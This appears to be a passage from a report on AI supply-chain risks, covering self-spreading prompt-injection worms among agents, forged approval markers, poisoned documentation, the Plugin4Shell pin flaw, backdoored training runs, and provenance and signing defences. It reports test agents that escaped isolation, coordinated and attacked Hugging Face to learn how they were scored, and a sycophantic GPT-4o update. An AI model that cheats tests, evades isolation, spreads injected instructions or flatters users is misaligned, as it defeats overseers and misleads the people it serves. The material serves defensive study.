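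One project uses markers to stop two agents from working on the same issue. An agent claims an issue by posting a hidden marker with its name, the time and a random number. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the first claim gets the issue. Other markers assign an issue to a particular agent or record the outcome of a review. A language model reads 986 of the markers as instructions, while ordinary software processes the other 533.

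Between June and September 2026, the rate rose from 1.9 to 10.1 markers per million new issues and pull requests. The monthly counts were 35, 84, 86 and 297, so most of the growth came in September. Five projects account for 56 percent of the markers, and the median project with markers has one star, so the practice is still concentrated in small projects. The true number of markers is probably much higher, because nearly half of those found were in comments, which the census sampled only sparsely.

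Forty-seven of the markers, in 10 projects, record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check, and these are the most useful to an attacker. Anyone who can comment could type the same text. Whether an agent would accept it depends on whether the project checks who posted the marker. Nakibly and Babo did not audit those checks. They found no attack that copied a real marker, although someone had sent a forged approval in a made-up format to a Microsoft project's triage agent.

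Nakibly and Babo advise projects to accept markers only from their own bots and trusted accounts. Google's repository already had that check, and adk-bot passed it. A list of trusted authors therefore needs to exclude any agent that might repeat a stranger's text. Nakibly and Babo prefer a signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status, for anything that grants permission. A label would have been a poor choice for Google, because applying labels was part of the triage agent's job.

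### When an instruction spreads itself

An instruction can also tell each agent that reads it to pass it on. Epidemiologists measure this kind of spread with R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents,

R = agents reached × share that read the message × chance that a reader follows it and passes it on

Suppose an infected agent's message reaches 20 others and half of them read it. If each reader has an 8 percent chance of passing it on, each infected agent infects an average of R = 20 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.8 others. The first agent therefore infects 0.8 others on average, those infect 0.64, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the chance is 12 percent, R = 20 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 1.2, and each round of infections is on average a fifth larger than the last until uninfected agents become scarce.

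An instruction with R above 1 can still die out early by chance. In the second example, if the ten readers of each message act independently, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out about two times in three.

Agents can also recover. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a model in which a session stops spreading unwanted behaviour when it corrects itself or when someone quarantines or resets it. In the simplest models of this kind, R is the rate at which an infected agent infects others divided by the rate at which infected agents recover. Doubling the recovery rate, for example by resetting agents sooner, would halve R.

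### How far instructions have spread in experiments

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, an early demonstration of instructions spreading from one agent to another. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits it with showing that self-copying prompts can spread through applications built on language models. It targeted email assistants that stored incoming messages in a searchable index and retrieved relevant ones when drafting new emails. An assistant could therefore copy a poisoned email into an outgoing message, which could then enter the next assistant's index. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that in attacks of this type, copying is built into how the system works, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the agent to spread anything.

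*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in a private network. An infected agent tried to get other agents in a shared chat to add the attack to their instruction files. OpenClaw loads these files whenever a session starts, so the attack survived restarts. Each newly infected agent then tried to spread the attack to others. Across 2,250 trials with five language models, 63 percent of attacks succeeded. In separate tests, the attack spread from agent to agent in chains of up to five hops.

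If that rate held at every hop, an infected agent that contacted only two others would have an R of about 1.3. The rate would probably fall with each hop, mainly because models tended to distort the text when they copied it. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that almost none of the public configurations they surveyed used the effective controls.

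Papadopoulos and colleagues found more resistance. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one a system prompt telling it to spread a belief. They counted another agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly promoted the belief. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune to a belief in AI supremacy that spread among agents running three other models. When the first agent could message only one other, the belief often did not spread beyond that agent.

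A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune to the attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, call the risk real but currently limited. Their attack had to persuade agents through conversation, and an attack that used a different route could avoid some of the agents' resistance.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads through ordinary files, without direct contact between agents. In its simulations, each person had an assistant with a private memory, and people shared reports and other documents. The attacker used a poisoned file to tell the assistant to remember an instruction and send every new file it wrote through the attacker's server. The server restored the instruction's original wording, which reduced the distortion that had weakened chains in the OpenClaw tests.

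The largest simulations had 30 assistants and started with three poisoned files. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. The attack reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90 to 100 percent of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. There were only 12 of these runs, so the values of R are rough.

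The researchers also measured exposure and compliance separately. When an uninfected assistant opened a file, the file contained the attack 18 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the model. Assistants that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal 69 to 100 percent of the time. Spread therefore depended more on how often assistants opened infected files than on whether they resisted the attack.

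Infected assistants also differ widely in how many others they infect, which an average R does not show. In the large runs, 53 percent of infected assistants infected no others, while the most active 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions. One file continued to infect assistants that read it for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Resetting an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could open the same file again.

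Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Every assistant in a simulation ran the same model, and the researchers tuned the attack to that model. Tuning took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 because of its cost. At that point, only about a fifth of attacks had reached a second hop. The attack would probably spread more slowly in an organisation that uses several models. Strict limits on outgoing connections would also block access to the attacker's server, though an assistant could still copy the instruction less accurately from memory.

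### Agents that coordinated without an attacker

Agents can also spread a harmful plan that no outsider wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then joined the attack on the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI confirms that its models used unauthorised channels and accessed outside systems, and says they were running with reduced safeguards.

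METR, which evaluates AI models, traces the attack to agents looking for ways to cheat the test, often because they had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Messages accumulated in one shared place, so newly started agents could read the earlier discussion, much as one infected file reached many readers in the simulations. More than 50 agents had joined within hours.

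One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often divided the work and passed parts of it on. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to this agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 percent. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of its analysis, though it describes them as often unreliable, and its data was missing a small part of the communication.

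The coordinator had no authority over the other agents. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Verifying the sender would not have stopped the assignments, because they came from OpenAI's own agents.

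## Errors passed downstream without an attacker

Many faults that spread down an AI supply chain begin as honest mistakes. A supplier makes an error in a model, prompt, dataset or manual, and passes it on to everyone who relies on that material. Checks for tampering offer little protection, because a faulty update from the real supplier carries a valid signature.

### Models that change without notice

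On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes those that score higher on several reward signals more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

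A simplified score with two signals shows how this can happen:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a candid answer rates 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one rates 0.6 and 0.9. If training gives approval a weight of 0.2 and quality the rest, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If approval's weight rises to 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Both signals measure something useful, but training favours the flattering answer once approval's weight exceeds one third.

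The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It now calls the release the wrong decision. The case suggests that people can notice problems that tests don't measure, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

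VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes mounting public criticism, including from Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had reached the same view from user feedback and its own monitoring. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty model for about five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. An organisation whose staff used ChatGPT had no particular reason to recheck its answers and could not restore the old version itself.

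A hosted model can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in Claude's answers to three bugs in the systems that run the model. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers configured for much longer prompts. The bug affected about 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third could make the model discard its most probable next token.

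Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, records that engineers had found the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September. Pinning the model version would not have protected a deployer, because the version had not changed. A deployer could have switched to another company's model, but for most of those six weeks nobody could have told it whether the fault was in Claude or in its own system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside commentators pointed to the difficulty of running the service on three different hardware platforms.

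### Wrong instructions in a vendor's prompt

A vendor can change a product's system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and the change reaches every user. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. The change was apparently deliberate, so it was an error only from the point of view of the people downstream. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

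These measures did not prevent a second failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to a software update that left outdated instructions in the prompt for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending politically correct people, and it echoed extremist posts. X users noticed both failures quickly because the bot's replies were public. xAI said the July fault was separate from the underlying model, so a company that used the model with its own prompt should have avoided the problem. People using Grok on X could only ignore the bot until xAI fixed it.

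Smaller prompt errors take longer to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the products built around its models. ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a developer's blog post, identifies them as an unannounced change to a default setting, a caching bug and one line in the system prompt that lowered an evaluation score by 3 percent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the reported symptoms varied widely.

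Anthropic had resolved all three problems by 20 April. They affected Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. Customers who sent requests directly to the model were unaffected. The insurer could therefore have avoided these errors by writing its own prompt and its own connecting software, but it would then have had to find its own mistakes.

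### Faulty data

A dataset can be faulty from the start. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image samples used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. Withdrawing the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list every model derived from the dataset, a problem that provenance records are meant to solve.

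A supplier can also introduce errors by changing how it prepares data. A vendor may clean its records differently, or a web archive may adopt a new rule for removing duplicates, without giving customers a new version number. Suppose the company that supplies the insurer's repair prices starts quoting them without tax. Each price still looks plausible, but garages' estimates now seem inflated, and the assistant recommends cutting valid claims. Nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the connecting software, so reviewing them would not reveal the cause.

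### Why nobody notices at first

Ordinary software often fails visibly when a supplier changes something. For example, a program that calls a missing function stops with an error message, which usually shows where the fault is. An AI system normally keeps returning fluent answers after such a change, and its operator's dashboards still show normal speed and few errors. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the observability gap, meaning that operators can't reliably detect a change in behaviour or trace it to the component that caused it.

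They describe an assistant whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its team rebuilds the document index after updating the search model, tightens a filter and edits the system prompt. Any of these changes could be responsible. To find out which, the team would need a record of the versions that produced each answer and a measure of how good the answers were before. Most systems for running models store neither, so the team may learn of the problem only when users complain.

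A deployer can create such a measure by regularly running the same set of test questions, but small declines are easy to miss. Suppose the insurer's assistant normally gets 90 percent of its test cases right and a faulty prompt lowers this to 87 percent. With two independent samples of 200 cases, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about three percentage points even when nothing has changed, so the decline would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,800 cases in each sample (for 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level). Reusing the same cases usually lowers this number, but the insurer still has to know the correct decision for each one.

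A poorly chosen test can also exaggerate a change. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent between March and June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test contained only primes. In their own tests, the March version labeled almost every number prime and the June version labeled almost none prime, so neither had shown much skill. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and found a fall from 84 to 51 percent. Cesarano and Monperrus repeat the later figures without mentioning the dispute.

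A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on an even mix of primes and composites, so the June result could reflect a change in the model's default answer rather than a lost ability. Either change would have caused much the same problem for a deployer whose software depended on the old answers.

### What a deployer can roll back

When an update to ordinary software causes trouble, a developer can reinstall the previous version from an earlier lock file. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this doesn't work for AI systems because of what they call the versioning gap. Many components work properly only in combinations that no file records. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers for searching, and a document index works only with the embedding model that built it. A prompt may rely on the way a particular model formats its answers. An operator can replace one component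 of such a pair and get no warning that the other no longer works with it.

Suppose the insurer's assistant worked well last week and fails today. The insurer has copies of last week's prompt, software, filters and document index, so it can restore them, but it doesn't have the hosted model's weights. If the supplier has replaced the model and stopped offering the old one, the insurer can't rebuild last week's system. Restoring everything else could make matters worse, since the old prompt and filters have never been tested with the new model.

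Suppliers can reduce the problem by offering dated versions. OpenAI offered developers both the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which allowed Chen and colleagues to compare them, although Cesarano and Monperrus write that users had no way to select an earlier version that year. Dated versions help until the supplier withdraws them, and they do not protect against faults like those on Anthropic's servers.

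Cesarano and Monperrus say that for a lasting guarantee, a deployer needs either its own copy of the component or a neutral registry whose history the supplier can't rewrite. An open-weight model meets the first condition because the insurer could download it and keep the file indefinitely, but the insurer would then have to run the model itself and decide when to accept improvements. With a hosted model, the insurer's guarantee depends on its contract with the supplier, including how much notice the supplier must give of changes.

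### Documentation that names packages nobody owns

An honest mistake can also create an opening for an attacker. Some companies' websites include a file called llms.txt, which describes the site or product for AI systems and may include installation commands. The Israeli start-up Pandex searched the files of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for commands that named software packages or web addresses nobody had registered. Anyone could register such a name and decide what an agent would download. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* lists typing errors, abandoned products and packages the companies had never published among the causes.

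News reports disagree on the counts. Tom's Hardware gives 237 faulty references in 8,565 files. Хакер's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) and the Bosnian news site Mondo give 227 in 8,265 files, collected from 6,214 domains. Both work out to about one faulty reference for every 36 files. Хакер and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* both report that 120 sites were affected, about 2 percent of the domains. Mondo appears to have mistaken the number of sites for the number of files.

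Pandex registered several of the free names and published harmless packages that contacted its server when they ran. Tom's Hardware reports a first contact after four minutes, which alone proves little because automated scanners also open new packages, as Aikido noted in the case of postmark-mcp. The later contacts are stronger evidence. Хакер reports one from a Fortune 500 company's network in under an hour, followed by several dozen from other companies. Pandex found that Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, had taken part in the installations.

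Pandex also tested agents with an ordinary request to build and run a small project from a vendor's documentation, with no mention of llms.txt and no planted instruction. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the package at least 90 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, at a medium effort setting, ran it 30 percent of the time. Tom's Hardware links high rates to more autonomous models, but the Opus result suggests that a capable model does not have to behave this way. The article does not give the number of trials.

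In at least one case, an attacker had claimed a name before Pandex found it. The login service Clerk offers a plugin that checks a customer's code for missing login protection, with a companion tool that repairs many files at once. Clerk's documentation tells developers to install the plugin first, but Clerk's file for AI agents included a command that runs the repair tool by name. If the plugin is already installed, the command runs the tool that came with it. Otherwise, it looks for a package of that name on npm. Clerk had never registered the name there, and an attacker had used it to publish malware.

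Clerk corrected the file after Pandex's warning. Clerk told the researchers that agents that got the tool from its plugin were safe, but that others could have installed the malware. Mondo adds that nobody knows whether the error led to any infections. The error was easy to miss because the command would have worked for a technical writer who tested it on a machine with the plugin.

It is also unclear how often agents read these files. Common Crawl cites a study in which Semrush, a marketing software company, monitored one site's server logs for two months and saw no visits from four well-known AI crawlers. However, those crawlers collect pages in bulk, while a coding agent consults documentation for a user's task, so a file that crawlers ignore can still lead an agent to install something.

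Companies can close this opening by checking that they own every package and address listed in their documentation, and by checking again whenever they retire a product. Deployers can't correct a vendor's file, but they can require agents to confirm who publishes a package before installing it.

### When many systems make the same mistake

When many deployers share a supplier, they receive its errors at the same time. If 100 insurers each use an assistant built on a separate model, and each assistant fails independently on 1 percent of days, about one fails on an average day and more than four rarely fail together. If all 100 rent the same model, and their assistants fail only when it does, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together on one day in a hundred. A driver whose insurer wrongly rejects a claim on that day would get the same wrong answer from any of the others.

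Renting models from different companies helps less than it might seem to. For two models that each make errors at rate p, the chance that both are wrong on the same case is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5 percent. An insurer that used the second model to check the first would then miss more than half of the first model's errors.

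*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Errors overlapped more between models with the same developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

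Part of this agreement may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will all give the correct answer and all be marked wrong. Accurate models also make few errors on easy questions, so their remaining errors tend to fall on the same difficult or badly worded ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

Models whose errors are otherwise unrelated can make the same mistake when they rely on the same faulty material. In Pandex's experiment, the agents used models from different companies, but they all read the vendor's documentation. A second agent asked to check the first one's installation command might well consult the same page and approve the command.

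## Signatures, provenance records and component inventories

Before installing a package, a developer or an agent can use a hash and a digital signature to check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. The same check works for any file, including a dataset, a skill or a model's weights.

### How a publisher signs a file and a buyer checks it

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two files with equal hashes are almost certainly identical.

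A hash alone offers little protection if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash listed beside it. A signature prevents this with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret, gives out the public key and computes

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

where H is the hash function and s is the signature. The buyer hashes the copy that arrived and computes

Verify(public key, H(copy), s)

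A signature check succeeds only if the copy matches the original and the signer held the private key. The buyer also has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, issues short-lived certificates tied to the account the publisher logs in with, and keeps a public log of signatures.

A model usually consists of many files, so Sigstore's model-signing tool and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue sign a manifest that lists the hash of each file (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs the project behind the Sigstore tool. A publisher's signature can be valid even if the model is faulty or malicious.

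### Pinning a component to one version

Pinning means telling an installer to accept only one version of a component. A pin to a version label fails if somebody moves the label to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy. Git, which GitHub and similar sites use to store code, gives each saved snapshot, or commit, its own 40-character hash. A pin to that hash should always lead to the same code. One project on GitHub set a three-day cooldown on updates, then replaced the movable labels in its build system with commit hashes, even for GitHub's own tools. Pinning stops unexpected changes, but it also keeps out security fixes until somebody updates the pin.

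Agent plugins, which can bundle skills, scripts and connections to MCP servers, often lack this protection. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that when updates have no pin or hash, one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. A marketplace can prevent this by pinning each plugin to the commit it reviewed, provided the agent installs only that commit.

### Plugin4Shell

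Four leading coding agents did not reliably enforce the pin that ties a plugin to an approved commit. AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, published the flaw on 17 September 2026 under the name Plugin4Shell. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked which code they had received. With the first three, an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch, a separate line of development, and give it the pinned commit's hash as its name. Git would then deliver the branch, while the agent reported that it had installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a similar weakness at a later step. AIR's remedy is one line of code that compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ.

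Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved a pin to a newer commit, the attacker's code could reach existing installations without the user clicking anything. The attacker still needed control of the repository, but that may not be rare. In separate research, AIR reported that 925 skills in active use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories.

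The branch trick also requires a code host that allows branch names resembling hashes, as Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers do. GitHub rejects such names. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub pointed to this restriction, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. The "millions" of affected agents in AIR's headline probably overstates the practical exposure, because many users have no plugin from a host where the trick works. However, restricting a marketplace to GitHub would not have protected Gemini CLI.

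AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it that month in Claude Code 2.1.179, though none of the nine release notes mentions it. OpenAI listed its fix in the changes for Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its report.

Google said in August that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. But FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) quotes Google's promise in May that organisations with paid licences would keep access and continue to get updates. Those customers could be using a supported product with a known flaw. The Hacker News reported that, as of 18 September, none of the vendors had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier many security teams use to track what they need to patch.

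### What provenance records and AI bills of materials contain

A pin identifies a file but does not record how it was made. A provenance record does this in a signed statement, which typically names the output's hash, the build service, the source code and the settings. In-toto, an open framework, produces such records for each step of a build. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. If the output of one step does not match the input of the next, the file changed in between.

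SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance for build records. At level 1 the record only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service has to generate and sign it, and at level 3 the service must also isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing the signing keys.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory that can list a model's version, base model, training datasets, licence, configuration, evaluation results and known limitations. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts, and software developers adapted it to list packages. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, as two widely used software formats. Both formats now have fields for AI. If the insurer had an up-to-date inventory that included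 indirect dependencies, it could quickly find out whether it used a compromised version of LiteLLM.

| Record | What a successful check establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pin to a hash | The file is the one somebody chose | The person who chose it may have missed a fault |
| Signature | The key holder signed this exact file | The signer may be malicious, mistaken or hacked |
| Provenance record | A named party vouches for these inputs and steps | That party, or the inputs, may be compromised |
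| AI bill of materials | If signed, who issued the list | The list may be false or incomplete |

### A validly signed model with a backdoor

Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attack that passes all of these checks, in which the attacker breaks into the computing cluster where a legitimate developer trains its models. Suppose the attacker adds poisoned documents to the data just before training begins. The cluster produces weights with a backdoor, and the developer's signing service signs them as usual. The provenance record lists the approved code and dataset, because the compromised cluster supplied that information.

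With ordinary software, an independent party can rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. This can work at scale. Liu and Tsai report that over 96 percent of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used Linux system, came out identical in rebuild tests, even though the testers deliberately varied the conditions.

Repeating a model's training gives different weights because graphics processors add long series of numbers in an order that can vary between runs, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Such differences are usually tiny, but they compound over millions of training steps.

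Bayes' rule shows what a mismatch between the two hashes is worth as evidence:

odds of tampering after a mismatch = odds before × P(mismatch | tampered) / P(mismatch | honest)

For a program with reproducible builds, an honest rebuild almost never produces a mismatch, so a mismatch is strong evidence of tampering. A retrained model almost always differs from the original, whether or not anyone tampered with it, so a mismatch doesn't change the odds of tampering. Retraining on data that already contains the poison wouldn't help either, since it would probably produce another model with the same backdoor.

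The buyer therefore has to trust whoever attests to the training. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto move this problem rather than solve it, because an attacker who controls the training environment or the attestation system can produce valid records for a poisoned model. Signing still makes attacks harder. If buyers check signatures, altering a file on a download site is no longer enough, and the attacker has to steal a key or break into the developer's systems.

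### Checking the steps that can be repeated

Cesarano and Monperrus propose dividing model production into parts that can be verified separately. Preparing the data, converting files and compressing the finished model can in principle give the same result every time, so outsiders could check these steps by repeating them and comparing hashes. Only training would then depend on attestation.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends signing each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and verifying it before the next stage uses it. It also calls for a manifest listing each data source's version, origin, checksum and token count. These measures can reveal that an insider swapped a file in storage, but not that a checkpoint already had a backdoor when the developer signed it.

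Liu and Tsai tested how well outsiders can check quantisation, one of the repeatable steps. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model can run on an ordinary computer. The model's developer often signs the original weights, while somebody else makes and publishes the quantised copy that people download. That publisher can sign the copy too, but neither signature proves that the copy was made from the original weights.

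Researchers examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. GGUF is a common format for quantised models. For 148 repositories, the source weights and any calibration data used in the conversion were available. But none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, so none met the researchers' standard for independent verification. The omission is partly because GGUF has no field for that information.

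The researchers then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. The published information was not enough to reproduce the main type of quantised file in any of the four. When the researchers supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and in some cases the exact precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched on x86 processors and five on Arm. Fixing the compiler setting, which is not the default, gave identical files on every platform tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 percent. So outsiders could check many quantised models if publishers recorded a few more settings.

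When repeating a step cannot give identical results, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking whether the new result falls within the range of honest variation. Liu and Tsai tried a version of this for quantisation, where honest copies differ only slightly. Their test detected randomly placed changes when they affected more than about 0.2 percent of the weights, and this threshold rose when they allowed for more kinds of computer. The test missed a targeted change to the part of the model that represents words. Training runs vary far more than quantised copies, so a similar check on training would probably let an attacker make larger changes undetected.

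Hardware attestation provides signed evidence of what ran during training. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed so that the computer's administrator cannot read or alter it. The processor hashes the program it loads and signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, using a key that the chip maker vouches for. In the example of the compromised cluster, this would expose the extra documents if the buyer knew the approved dataset's hash. It would not help if the data was poisoned before approval, and the buyer would have to trust the chip maker. Cesarano and Monperrus call the approach promising but say it does not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

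### Tracing the models built on LAION-5B

Provenance records should also help people search in the other direction, from a faulty component to everything built on it. After finding the abuse images in LAION-5B, the Stanford Internet Observatory recommended that developers retire the models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. Nobody could do this systematically, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

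*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, of which only 14 percent disclosed their training datasets. If models built on LAION-5B had disclosed theirs at the same rate, a search for the dataset's name would have missed about six in seven of them. Later copies are harder to trace because every link back to the dataset has to be on record. If half of fine-tuned models named their parent, and half of quantised copies named the fine-tuned model they came from, the chance of tracing a quantised copy back to the dataset would be 0.14 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.5 percent.

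Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent this kind of ancestry, because both formats assume predictable steps and a single parent, while a merged model has several. The objection about parents seems too strong, since both formats allow a record to list several inputs. The other gaps are harder to dispute. The records have no standard way to describe the randomness in training or the decision to release one candidate model over another, and companies have no agreed way to link their records to each other's.

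Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed lineage claims, in which a developer signs a statement about a model's origins, for example that its training data did not include LAION-5B, without revealing the rest of the data. Buyers could search these claims automatically. A signature would provide evidence of who made a claim, but not of whether the claim is true. Developers have reasons to disclose as little as possible, including trade secrets, data licences and the risk of being sued over what they disclose. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore expect that contracts or regulation will have to make some disclosures compulsory.

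### How widely suppliers use these records in 2026

There seems to be no reliable count of how many AI models are signed or come with an AI bill of materials. The largest recent study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), instead measures the completeness of bills of materials generated from the information on each model's page. It used an OWASP tool to generate one for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million public models.

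Every generated document had the required fields, but this is little evidence of the publishers' thoroughness, because the tool creates the basic structure itself. Information about limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often thin or missing. A company that generated its own inventory from these pages would get a valid file that lacked many important details.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the limited use of bills of materials to low awareness, immature tools and competing formats. It also finds that most mainstream training platforms put ease of use ahead of making runs verifiable. Its software creates a signed AI bill of materials during training, recording the datasets and the environment. Recording these details during the run is more useful than filling in a form later, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a training run from the finished weights. The motor insurer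 could use such a tool if it fine-tuned an open model itself. For the hosted model it rents, it could record little more than the model's name, the version offered and whatever the supplier chose to disclose.

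## Scanners and filters that look for malicious content

The motor insurer can confirm that a skill came from its usual author and still not know whether it is safe to run. Scanners address this by examining what a component contains or does. A registry can scan uploads, a company can scan components before installing them, and a filter can check each document before an agent reads it.

### Patterns, models and sandboxes

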